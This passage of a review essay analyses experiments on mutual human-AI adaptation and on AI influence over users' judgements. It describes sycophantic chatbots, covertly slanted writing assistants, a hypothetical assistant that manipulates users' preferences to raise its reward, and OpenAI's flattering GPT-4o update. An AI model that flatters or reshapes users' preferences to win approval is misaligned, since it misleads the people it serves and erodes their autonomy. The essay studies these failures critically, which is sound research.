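The scouts' method of inference has a literal and a pedagogic part. The literal part assumes that people tend to accept routes that serve their goals. The probability that someone accepts a route is

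exp(β θ·f₁) / (exp(β θ·f₁) + exp(β θ·f₀))

where θ is the list of weights, f₁ is the expected progress on each goal if the scouts' plan includes the route, f₀ is the expected progress if it does not, and β measures how consistently the person chooses the better option. The scouts shift their weights in whatever direction makes the person's answers more probable. If someone accepts a route towards a half-explored device, for instance, the weight on investigating devices goes up and the others go down.

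In the pedagogic part, the scouts assume that people also answer in order to teach. Three proposals allow eight combinations of answers. The scouts work out how each combination would have changed their weights, and assume that the person favours those that bring the weights closer to the true ones. Since the scouts do not know the true weights, they use the result of the literal update instead. They then take a further step in the direction that distinguishes the person's actual answers from the alternatives.

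Yuan and colleagues gave all the scouts this algorithm and varied only what participants saw. Of the 135 people in the analysis, 45 saw the proposed routes with no reasons. Another 45 saw a brief explanation of each route's main benefit, such as being in the top 1% for saving time. The remaining 45 saw both the brief explanation and a full one, which covered the route's costs and how the scouts' weights were changing.

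The main measure was Kendall's rank correlation, which compares the scouts' ranking of the goals with the true one. It equals the share of pairs of goals in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. If there are no ties, a correlation of 0.2 means that 60% of pairs are in the right order.

| What participants saw | Rank correlation between inferred and true weights | Approximate share of pairs in the right order |
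|---|---|---|
| Routes only | 0.2 | 60% |
| Brief explanations | 0.4 | 70% |
| Full explanations | 0.5 | 75% |

The groups differed significantly from a quarter of the way through the game until the end, but the scouts did not learn significantly more with full explanations than with brief ones. Participants also estimated the weights the scouts were using. Those who saw only routes did not improve at this as the game went on. In the second half, people with full explanations were significantly more accurate than those in either of the other groups.

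One likely reason the scouts improved is that explanations told participants what a route would achieve, such as saving time, which is hard to predict on an unexplored map. This corrects the same kind of mistake as in the earlier example of the time-saving plan. If this is right, most of the benefit came from learning about the routes rather than the scouts. That would also explain why full explanations improved participants' understanding of the scouts without clearly improving the scouts' learning. Yuan and colleagues suggest two other reasons: participants may have had no attention to spare, or yes-or-no answers may have been too crude to convey what else they had understood.

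Some features of the study make the exact figures uncertain. Of the 148 participants who passed the attention checks, Yuan and colleagues excluded 13 whose alignment scores were outliers, including seven from the group with full explanations. Excluding people based on the outcome can distort the differences between groups. People with full explanations also played for 32 minutes on average, compared with 21 for those who saw only routes, so they may have thought harder about each answer. Extra time cannot explain much of the benefit of brief explanations, though, because the group that received them played for only 22.5 minutes.

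Trust in the scouts did not differ significantly between groups. The scouts always reached their destination, so participants had little reason to distrust them. Yuan and colleagues left the effect of alignment on task performance for later work, so the experiment does not show whether better-informed scouts did better on their missions.

### Teaching people what the algorithm assumes

A more direct lesson is to tell people how a system will interpret their choices. This matters when RLHF trains a system on tasks with many steps, because people comparing two stretches of behaviour can mean different things by "better". A person might prefer the stretch that earned more (a higher "partial return") or the one with fewer mistakes (less "regret").

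Suppose a delivery vehicle loses one point per move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. It starts six moves away, and a rater compares two routes of three moves each. Route A collects the only two coins but ends seven moves from the destination. Route B collects none and ends three moves away.

| | Points earned during the route | Points still available afterward | Total | Regret |
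|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | −1 | 43 | 42 | 2 |
| Route B | −3 | 47 | 44 | 0 |

The usual formula for comparisons predicts that a rater who judges by partial return will choose A 88% of the time, and that one who judges by regret will choose B 88% of the time. An algorithm that assumes the wrong rule will therefore misinterpret even sincere answers.

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to close this gap by changing how people answer. All participants first learned the point values for a delivery game like this one. Some then learned to calculate partial return or regret and practised with feedback, while a control group did not. Each person compared 50 pairs of routes, and an algorithm used the answers to infer the point values. In a second experiment, people took the same lesson but then judged routes in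 a different game. A third experiment changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to one about immediate outcomes or good decision-making. The table compares each change with its control group.

| Change | Did answers fit the intended rule better? | Did the algorithm learn better behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| Lesson on partial return | Yes (p < 0.01) | No, it did worse |
| Lesson on regret | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
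| Lesson on partial return, then a new game | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Lesson on regret, then a new game | No clear difference | Yes |
| Question about immediate outcomes | Yes (p < 0.05) | Yes |
| Question about decision-making | Slightly, but not significantly | Yes |

Each group had only nine or ten people, and the last column relies on comparing performance curves by eye. The paper's conclusion states that all the training led the algorithm to learn better, which contradicts the first row.

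Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute that failure to answers that fit more than one set of values. For example, the two routes in each pair have the same number of steps, so adding two points to the reward for every step would leave each comparison unchanged. But the vehicle would then earn more by wandering around than by reaching its destination. People can therefore learn exactly what an algorithm assumes, answer accordingly and still leave it with worse values than before.

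Developers could also change the algorithm instead of training people. In the second experiment, the control group's untrained answers fitted the regret rule better than the trained group's answers fitted partial return. An algorithm that assumed regret would have suited these people without training, although regret is harder to compute. The results for the reworded questions also suggest that a better interface can partly replace training.

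### Rules that people and systems can both edit

The scouts and the delivery algorithm had to infer what people wanted. Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Editable XAI*, instead let people rewrite a system's reasoning. (XAI stands for explainable AI.) Their program, CoExplain, uses a few facts about a person or a house to predict whether the person has a high income, whether they have heart disease, or whether the house is expensive. The predictions come from a small neural network, but users see a flowchart of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a house's living area is above a certain size. The program connects the two as follows:

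1. To show its reasoning, it fits a flowchart to the network's predictions. The two agreed in about 97% of cases.
2. When a user edits the flowchart, it builds a network with the same structure and logic.
3. On request, it trains that network on data to improve the user's rules. It can adjust only the cut-off values or rearrange the tests as well.

The last step minimizes

error on the data + a × disagreement with the user's predictions + b × changes to the user's flowchart

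and users set a and b with sliders. High values keep the result close to what the user wrote.

Chen and colleagues randomly assigned 43 people to read the AI's rules, edit rules by hand, or edit them jointly with the program. All participants first received a "guideline" rule as background knowledge. The researchers had derived this rule from one part of the data and trained the AI on another part, which ensured that the AI and its users would disagree. The "user knowledge" therefore came largely from the experimenters, though participants could add their own ideas.

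For 20 cases in each task, participants predicted the AI's answer, first without the flowchart and then with it. The table shows how often they were right.

| Task | Read only | Edited by hand | Edited jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 66.6%, then 77.1% | 80.6%, then 87.5% | 81.4%, then 91.9% |
| House prices | 61.6%, then 61.9% | 82.5%, then 89.6% | 80.6%, then 87.6% |
| Heart disease | 60.5%, then 74.4% | 89.2%, then 92.8% | 84.4%, then 93.9% |

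Editing seems to help a lot, but the people who edited were partly predicting rules they had written themselves. As one put it, "I know the rule well because I created it." People in the read-only group had to predict an AI trained on different data, after reading a guideline that conflicted with it. So we can't tell from this comparison how much editing teaches people about an unfamiliar system. A fairer test would ask all three groups to predict an AI someone else had edited.

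Changing the AI to match its users also changed its accuracy:

| Test data | Read only | Edited by hand | Edited jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's original data | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| The guideline data | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |

On the guideline data, the results varied by task, and the overall difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Taking the averages at face value, joint editing is better than leaving the AI unedited if more than about 26% of a user's cases resemble the guideline data, and editing by hand is better than leaving it unedited if more than about 47% do. Joint editing was also more accurate than hand editing on both kinds of data, and took 3.4 minutes instead of 7.2.

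These rules describe facts that do not depend on what the user wants, such as whether a patient has heart disease, so an AI that adopts the user's rules may also adopt the user's mistakes. In an earlier study with 14 people, most preferred rules that matched their own logic, even though the guideline rules were more accurate. The opposite danger is that users rely too much on the AI. Participants who edited jointly accepted about 90% of the program's suggested changes, and one said they had not insisted on their own structure because "the AI will just give me a better one." Chen and colleagues did not report how many of the accepted changes were improvements.

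They also simulated a system that learns from labelled examples without showing anyone its rules. On the heart disease task, it needed 148 labels to match the guideline as well as CoExplain did. They estimate that a person would need about 16 minutes to label that many. The labels came from the guideline rule, so the simulation leaves out a real user's mistakes and changes of mind.

### Adapting without understanding

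People can also adapt to a system without learning how it works. Researchers have studied this kind of mutual adaptation for decades. *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (2025), a review, includes a 2005 navigation-system study that measured performance. Performance may improve because people have learned about the system or because they have learned to go along with it.

In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017), 51 people used a joystick to steer a robot arm and clear two bottles from a table. Participants chose which bottle to take first, and the researchers then designated the other one as the better choice. This imitated cases where the robot has information that its user lacks, such as that one bottle is too heavy.

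The robot's model of its user includes their goal and their "adaptability", α, which is the probability that they switch to the robot's goal when the two disagree. If they keep pushing the joystick the other way, the robot lowers its estimate of α. The better bottle is worth 11 points, the other is worth 10, and each step of disagreement reduces the score by up to 0.32. In a simplified version of the problem, where the user switches with probability α at each step, disagreement lasts 1/α steps on average and reduces the score by 0.32/α. Getting the better bottle gains one point, so the robot should insist if α is above 0.32 and give way if it is below.

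Nikolaidis and colleagues compared this mutually adapting robot with a fixed robot, which always took the better bottle, and a user-following robot, which always helped users reach the bottle they wanted. By the third and last trial, 9 of the 16 people working with the mutually adapting robot were going for the better bottle. Of the 17 people working with the user-following robot, 15 kept to their original choice in all three trials. Participants trusted the mutually adapting robot significantly more than the fixed robot, and not significantly less than the user-following one. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) summarizes similar results from three settings.

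The trust results have two weaknesses. The researchers told users of the two adaptive robots that the robot had "a mind of its own", but gave users of the inflexible robot no such warning. Those users may have trusted their robot less partly because its behaviour surprised them. The groups were also so small that the study could have missed a real difference in trust between the two adaptive robots.

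More importantly, the experiment doesn't show that users understood why they should switch. The robot steered them through its movements, and would have done so just as effectively if it had been wrong about the bottles. The inflexible robot scored highest because the researchers had decided in advance that its choice was correct. If they had measured how often people got the bottle they asked for, the obedient robot would have scored highest.

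*Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues, 2017) describes a follow-up experiment in which a robot could speak while it helped people carry a table in an online simulation. All the participants changed their strategy when the robot could give commands such as "Let's rotate the table clockwise", compared with 60% when it could only move. A statement about its own reasoning, "I think I know the best way of doing the task", did not have a similar effect, because many people doubted it.

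People had no way to check that statement. The researchers contrast it with a driving study in which messages such as "There is an obstacle ahead" improved performance, since a driver can see the obstacle. In the table task, a more useful explanation might have been that the robot's sensors could not detect the exit properly when it faced the room. The commands worked better than the vague explanation, but people can follow a command without understanding the system that gave it.

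Communication also takes attention. In *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), people made burgers with an AI agent in a video-game kitchen. "Theory of mind" means inferring what someone else believes or intends. Every participant played with two versions of the agent, only one of which had a module that regularly used a language model to infer the person's habits and plans. The researchers also divided participants into four groups by who could send messages: both partners, only the person, only the agent, or neither.

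Of the 80 people who took part, 68 provided usable data. Their average best scores were as follows:

| Who could send messages | Agent without the module | Agent with the module |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 163.8 | 165.0 |
| Only the agent | 168.5 | 169.7 |
| Only the person | 175.6 | 168.5 |
| Neither | 177.2 | 180.8 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that two-way communication lowers performance. In their discussion, they call the effect of communication on scores statistically significant, but they give no p-value for it in their results. The gap between two-way communication and silence is about 15 points, the value of the cheapest burger. Based on the published averages and standard deviations, this gap is only about 1.5 to 1.6 standard errors with either agent, so chance could plausibly explain it. The stronger evidence is that teams with two-way communication made an average of 0.77 more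 mistakes, such as missed orders and kitchen fires, than teams in which only the person could send messages (p < 0.01).

Even so, the experiment provides little evidence about two-way conversation, because hardly any took place. Most people who could send messages sent fewer than one per game. They reported that sending messages distracted them from cooking, and many of those who received messages found them hard to follow and watched the agent's movements instead. Messages that help someone decide whether to approve a payment may be a nuisance in a task that requires quick reactions, such as this cooking game.

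The module that inferred people's intentions did not significantly affect scores either, although people felt better understood by the agent that had it. When the agent played with a rule-based program instead, it averaged 136 points with the module and 115.5 without it, over ten games each. That difference could be chance, but if the module did help there, the benefit did not carry over to games with people.

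### Which conditions are missing

The table shows how each study's set-ups fit the four conditions needed to test whether both directions are necessary.

| Study | Neither | Value learning only | User education only | Both | Main outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Missing | Routes without explanations | Missing | Routes with explanations | Accuracy of both models |
| Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues | Missing | No lesson | Missing | Lesson on how the algorithm interprets choices | Fit of people's answers, learned behaviour |
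| Chen and colleagues (CoExplain) | Missing | Simulated only | Rules to read | Rules to edit | Predictions of the AI, the AI's accuracy |
| Nikolaidis and colleagues (robot arm) | Inflexible robot | Obedient robot | Missing | Missing, since the adaptive robot steered people without teaching them | Points, trust |
| Zhang and colleagues | Silent agent without the module | Silent agent with the module | Messages without the module | Messages with the module | Game score |

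Only Zhang and colleagues' experiment has an entry in every column. Among people who could not send messages, the module added 3.6 points when the agent was silent and 1.2 when it sent messages. The two directions therefore showed no sign of strengthening each other, though differences this small could easily be due to chance. The conditions are also weak stand-ins for value learning and user education. The agent without the module still adjusted its behaviour based on the game's history, and messages of up to ten words about the next burger do not teach people how the agent works or when it fails.

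The Scout Exploration Game gives the best evidence that user education can improve value learning. But it does not show that value learning fails without education, because the scouts' estimates improved significantly during the game even when participants saw no explanations. It also cannot show how much explanations would help if the scouts learned nothing.

Results from other experiments cannot fill these gaps. Rismani and colleagues used a writing assistant to test education alone, and the BiCA simulation compared one-way with two-way adaptation between programs, but their tasks and outcomes were too different to combine. The claim of necessity also requires a standard of acceptable safety, and none of the five studies in the table set one.

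Adding two groups whose scouts kept their initial equal weights could make the scout game a more complete test. Only one of these groups would see explanations. Researchers would score each mission by the participant's true weights and include some dangerous proposals to measure how often people accepted routes they should have rejected.

Such a test would need many more people. Suppose 70% of missions end safely with value learning alone and the standard is 75%. With 45 people per group and one mission each, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points, too wide to show that value learning alone falls short. Reducing it to five points would take about 320 people per group, or nearly 1,300 in all. Having each person play several missions would reduce that number, but playing would teach people how the scouts behave, even in the groups meant to receive no education.

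## Experiments on how AI systems change their users' judgements and preferences

Most of the experiments that measured alignment in both directions assigned participants their goals, so the systems had little chance to change what people wanted. In ordinary use, AI systems can change what people want, which strengthens the objection that "aligning humans to AI" could mean making people conform to machines. A mild example of such conformity is the lessons that trained people to answer the way a preference-learning algorithm assumed they would.

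The objection also affects how researchers measure success. Suppose a news app estimates that a reader wants 60% politics and 40% celebrity gossip, when the reader actually wants 90% and 10%. The app can close the gap by correcting its estimate, or by showing so much gossip that the reader comes to want 40%. Either way, its value model ends up matching the user. Researchers who report only the match could therefore mistake a change in the user for successful value learning.

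### How people pick up a system's bias

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested whether biased AI systems make people more biased, with 1,401 participants in all. In the first experiment, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether the faces were more sad or more happy on average. Half of the groups were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 judgements, and it classified 65% of new groups as more sad.

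The network exaggerated the bias because people's judgements were inconsistent. When a network cannot predict individual answers, it can still do slightly better than chance by favouring the more common one. Glickman and Sharot confirmed this with two artificial sets of answers, each 53% "more sad". The network's bias stayed at three percentage points when the answers were otherwise correct, but it answered "more sad" every time when they were random.

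New participants then judged 300 groups of faces. For each group, they gave an answer, saw a partner's answer, and could change their own. The partner's answers came either from the network or from other people, and the researchers sometimes mislabelled the source. Each condition had 50 participants.

| Source of the partner's answers | What participants believed | "More sad" answers, first 50 groups | "More sad" answers, last 50 groups |
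|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 50.7% | 61.4% |
| AI | A person | 50.5% | 55.3% |
| People | AI | 49.0% | 54.6% |
| People | A person | No significant change | No significant change |

These percentages include only the answers people gave before seeing their partner's view of the same faces, so the increase shows that people had learned the bias and were not just copying their partner.

People were influenced by whether they believed their partner was an AI, as well as by its answers. They changed their minds in about 32% of disagreements when they believed the partner was an AI, whether or not it was, compared with 11–17% when they believed it was human. Their mental model of AI, which included the idea that it was probably better at the task, made them easier to influence.

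An accurate system can improve people's judgement in the same way. In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of dots were moving to the right, and worked with several algorithms in turn. After working with an accurate one, their average error fell from 15.0 percentage points to 13.5. A biased one, whose estimates were about 25 points too high, raised their average overestimate from 0.6 points to 2.7, a small effect (d = 0.28, where d is the difference in standard deviations). The effect was larger (d = 0.72) in a follow-up where 50 people worked only with the biased algorithm. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but by the researchers' standardized measures, the two had influenced them equally.

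The third experiment used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, which produced white men 85% of the time when prompted for pictures of a financial manager. Participants looked at six photographs of people of different races and sexes and picked the person most likely to be a financial manager, both before and after seeing some of the generated pictures. They chose white men 32% of the time before and 38% after. The choices of a control group that saw abstract patterns instead did not change significantly.

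Glickman and Sharot did not test how long the effects last. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023) reports that people kept making a biased system's errors in a simulated diagnosis task after its advice stopped, but this too was within one experiment. Influence can also reduce a bias. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (2025), AI recommendations strengthened or reversed participants' gender stereotypes, depending on which way the recommendations leaned. Evidence that a system changes people's judgements is therefore not enough to show that it harms them.

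### Writing assistants that move opinions

Many questions people discuss with AI have no right answer, unlike those about the faces and dots. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had an assistant that suggested ways to continue their text, based on GPT-3, an early large language model. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue either that social media was good for society or that it was bad.

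In a survey afterwards, 45% of people who had used the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone (d = 0.22). The critical assistant moved opinions the other way by a similar amount (d = 0.19). Since the two assistants had opposite effects, merely having an assistant cannot explain the results. The shifts were small, but the task took only about six minutes.

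People wrote 63% of their sentences without any help from the assistant, and even those who spent four to six minutes on their posts expressed noticeably different opinions depending on which assistant they had. This shows that they were not simply accepting text to finish sooner.

Few participants noticed the slant. Only 10% of those whose view the assistant agreed with said its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those it disagreed with. About a third of the participants it agreed with and a fifth of those it disagreed with thought it had affected their argument. The split between the groups is approximate because the researchers asked participants only at the end what they had believed beforehand, and the assistant had slightly shifted those answers too.

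*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) reports two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people, in which attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position. *Science Advances* published the study in March 2026. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, the topics included the death penalty, standardized testing and voting rights for felons, on which people might be expected to have firmer opinions. Most participants were unaware of the assistant's bias. A summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, puts the shift at about half a point on a five-point scale. It also says that opinions moved even when people did not accept the suggested text, and that warnings about bias made no meaningful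 difference.

Other warnings do reduce influence, though this is not always good for the user. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which people talked to ChatGPT about their misconceptions. ChatGPT persuaded people less when they had heard claims that it was politically biased, so they kept more of their misconceptions.

### Advice that takes the user's side

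A sycophantic system can strengthen whatever the user already believes, even if it has no position of its own. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first tested 11 language models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. Forum users had judged all these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the posters 51% of the time on average.

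Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined being one of the posters and read a reply that either supported or criticized what they had done. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Everyone then rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how right they thought they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing. The table shows the difference in ratings between people who got supportive replies and those who got critical ones.

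| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real dispute | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

People who had read supportive replies were also less likely to apologize or admit fault in their messages to the other person in the dispute. 50% of them did so, compared with 75% of those who had read critical replies.

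Participants nevertheless preferred the supportive chatbot. After the live chat, its users rated it 8% higher on competence and 9% higher on integrity than users of the critical chatbot rated theirs, and they were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. A developer who measured only satisfaction, trust or repeat use would conclude that sycophancy had improved the product.

Participants trusted a reply less when it was labelled as coming from an AI rather than a human, but it affected their judgement of the dispute just as much. Many also failed to recognize one-sided support. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in a preprint of the study that participants called the supportive chatbot "objective" or "fair" about as often as the critical one.

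The experiments had no neutral condition, which makes it harder to say how much harm sycophancy did. According to the preprint, the researchers told one chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. Some of the difference between the groups may therefore come from the critical chatbot making people feel more guilty. There was a consensus that the person was wrong in the imagined disputes, but the real conflicts were deliberately ambiguous. The chatbot's stance clearly influenced people, but some of those who became less willing to apologize in the real conflicts may not have owed an apology, so it is less clear who was misled.

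### Whose preferences count when preferences change

Deciding whether a change is harmful requires a standard, and a person's own preferences may not provide one if those preferences have changed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) modelled this problem formally in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In the usual model, a single function R(s, a, s′) gives the value of moving from state s to state s′ by action a. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a family of functions, R_θ(s, a, s′), where θ is the person's current state of mind, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change both s and θ.

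In their main example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob, who does not want to see them. The first showing is worth −100 to him, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later showing is then worth +100. If the system has to maximize Bob's satisfaction at each moment,

Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

the total over n showings is 100(n − 2). This is positive from the third showing on, at which point converting Bob becomes the best policy. The original Bob would want the AI never to do this, while the converted Bob would want it never to stop.

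Counting only Bob's original preferences would protect him here. But if he had started out as a conspiracy theorist, a system following the same rule would try to keep him one, and to convert him back if he ever changed his mind. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules, five of which appear in the table, and find that each either permits harmful influence or is too cautious to be useful.

| Preferences that count | Main problem |
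|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | The system gains by making the person easier to satisfy |
| Those the person ends up with | The person's earlier objections count for nothing |
| Those the person starts with | The system can prevent a genuine change of mind |
| Those the person would have developed without the system | The system has no reason to help the person do better than that |
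| All those the person could come to have | The system may act only if none of them would object, which often means doing nothing |

The other three rules make the system ignore the future, forbid it from affecting preferences at all, or treat one set of preferences as correct. A system that ignores the future can still learn to offer clickbait, because it brings immediate reward. Forbidding any effect on preferences would rule out much of what a tutor or therapist does. The last rule requires someone to decide which preferences are correct.

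This complicates the bidirectional framework. Its proponents want systems to keep up with people's changing aims, but a system rewarded for satisfying people's current aims can also gain by changing them. Carroll and colleagues also point out that the same mathematical structure can describe influence that seems desirable. If the conspiracy theories were instead piano lessons that Bob hates at first and later loves, the numbers would be identical, so distinguishing education from manipulation requires information beyond those numbers.

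### When systems know more about people than people know about them

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West of the Swiss university EPFL argued in a June 2026 editorial in *Science* that AI is beginning to know more about people than people know about AI. They believe AI may not remain intelligible for much longer, as Pettersen (2026) recounts in *When the Creation Becomes Opaque*.

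A summary by the Beijing news site 千龙网, *《科学》杂志刊发社论称* (2026), lists three trends behind this argument. AI increasingly designs and improves other AI in ways people cannot follow. AI systems also communicate with one another more, and may drift from human language and reasoning. Agents that adapt to their users are building increasingly detailed models of those users. TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI* quotes the editorial's claim that these models may include "latent drivers such as fear, uncertainty, and the need for social belonging".

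Horvitz and West warn that AI outputs may come to fit what people expect instead of what is true, while people become less curious and sceptical about AI. They conclude that, as well as monitoring the systems' behaviour, people need to understand how AI is reshaping their goals and judgements, and to remain willing and able to question it.

If this is right, value learning without user education may be dangerous as well as insufficient. A system with a detailed model of a user's values can better predict which message will influence that user, and a user who does not understand the system is less likely to notice the influence.

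The experiments support only part of the argument. They show that people often don't notice a system's influence, but that influence did not depend on the system having much information about them. The slanted writing assistant had the same hidden instructions for every user, and the network that judged faces had no information about its partners. In the five-day trial of personalized chatbots, giving the chatbots personal information did not make people accept impossible suggestions more often. But none of these studies tested an agent that had learned about someone over months and had a reason to change that person's mind.

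### Telling education from manipulation

User education is also meant to change people, so the bidirectional view needs a way to distinguish it from manipulation. Four criteria seem reasonable: what the system conveys is true, the person knows it is trying to influence them, they are free to reject it, and they endorse the change afterwards. The experiments show that each criterion can fail when used alone.

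Truth is not enough, because a selection of true statements can mislead. An assistant that suggested only accurate sentences about the benefits of social media could still leave a writer with a lopsided view. Knowing that advice comes from an AI does not always help either, since people who knew this were no less affected by its support. Participants in the writing experiments were free to ignore the suggestions, but that freedom offers little protection against influence that people do not notice. And a user's endorsement may itself result from the influence, as it does for the converted Bob.

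A stricter version of the last criterion would require endorsement after the person has learned what the system did. Cheng and colleagues told participants at the end which kind of chatbot they had used. If the researchers had then asked for the ratings again, they could have seen how many people still held their new opinions.

In an easy case, Muse would have told Robb before his first sale that it could agree deals and send out his address, and shown him how to turn this off. Carroll and colleagues imagine a harder case, in which Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. Because its training rewards her future satisfaction, the assistant soothes her worries about health until she eats badly and is happy about it. The case would be even harder if everything the assistant told her were true.

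| Criterion | Robb and the notice | Alice and the reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | Yes | Each statement is true, but the assistant leaves out the long-term risks |
| Awareness | Yes | She knows it is reassuring her, but not that its training rewards her satisfaction |
| Freedom to reject | Yes, he can ignore the notice | Yes, she can ignore the reassurance |
| Endorsement | Very likely, even with full information | Yes now, but she would have objected at the start |

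The notice passes all four tests. It also doesn't change Robb's values. He cared about privacy before he read the notice, and now he can choose settings that protect his privacy. The reassurance changes how Alice ranks health against pleasure, which is a deeper kind of change, and it fails the awareness test and arguably the truth test.

Suppose the assistant corrects those failures by telling Alice about the risks and how its training works, and she still prefers her new diet. The change in her preferences would then mostly meet the criteria, but she would not have approved of it when she asked for help. Some people would say she has made an informed choice, others that the assistant broke a promise. She could have reduced the problem by deciding at the start which kinds of persuasion to allow, though she might later want to change that decision too. The criteria can therefore identify clear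 manipulation, but they cannot settle every conflict between a person's earlier and later wishes.

Shen and colleagues can reply to the charge of conformity that their framework also aims to help people criticize AI, so a user who learns to find a system's errors and reject its output counts as a success. The notice to Robb fits this aim well, since it would probably lead him to let Muse do less.

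This answers the objection as far as what the framework is meant to do. But the framework also covers how people adapt their behaviour to AI, and the experiments show that people can adapt without noticing or choosing to. To rule out conformity, researchers need to measure what people want before and after they use a system, and compare them with people who did not use it. For the news app, this would show whether the 30-point gap closed because the estimate rose to 90% politics or because the reader's preference fell to 60%.

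## Evidence from everyday use

Researchers need a comparison group to tell whether a system has learned about its users or changed them, and everyday use rarely provides one. People choose which AI system to use, what to ask it and when to stop using it, so a difference between two groups of users may come from who they are rather than what the system did. But everyday use does show people pursuing real goals with real consequences, on a larger scale than laboratory studies can. The companies that sell the systems own most of the data, so findings that favor their products warrant caution.

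### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model most people used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its updates on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

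A weighted sum shows how that can happen. Suppose the primary signal takes one point off a flattering answer and users' ratings add two. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and users' ratings have 20%, flattery loses 0.8 points and gains 0.4, so training discourages it. If the primary signal's weight falls to 60%, flattery loses 0.6 points and gains 0.8, so training encourages it. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI did not give its weights.

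Before the release, OpenAI had run automated tests, asked expert staff to try the model, and run an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new version and the rest keep the old one. The automated tests generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the model. Some of the experts thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and none of the tests required for release measured it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the model, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

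By Sunday 27 April, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

This was value learning from approval on a very large scale, and it went wrong as one would expect from the experiments. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The A/B test could not reveal the mistake because it measured much the same thing that the new signal rewarded. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues had likewise preferred the chatbot that took their side.

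The episode does not establish that the ratings caused the sycophancy. OpenAI released several changes together and offered only an "early assessment" that each "may have played a part". To isolate the effect of the ratings, OpenAI would have to train versions of the model that each left out one change, then compare how sycophantic they were.

Users also had little chance to adjust. OpenAI expected the update to be subtle, so it did not announce it proactively, and it included too little information about the changes in its release notes. People used to the old version had no warning that the new one would agree with them more readily. A warning might not have helped much, because people in experiments often failed to recognize one-sided support. The rollback protected users whether or not they understood the problem.

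### Signs of harm in 1.5 million conversations

Ratings are a poor guide to where a conversation leads. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of harm in the conversations themselves. It analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by the AI company Anthropic, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, so the developer was studying its own product.

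They describe a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. For example, someone might be deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI system could mislead them about whether endangered species live there, pressure them into ranking economic needs above nature, or draft a public comment that misstates their view.

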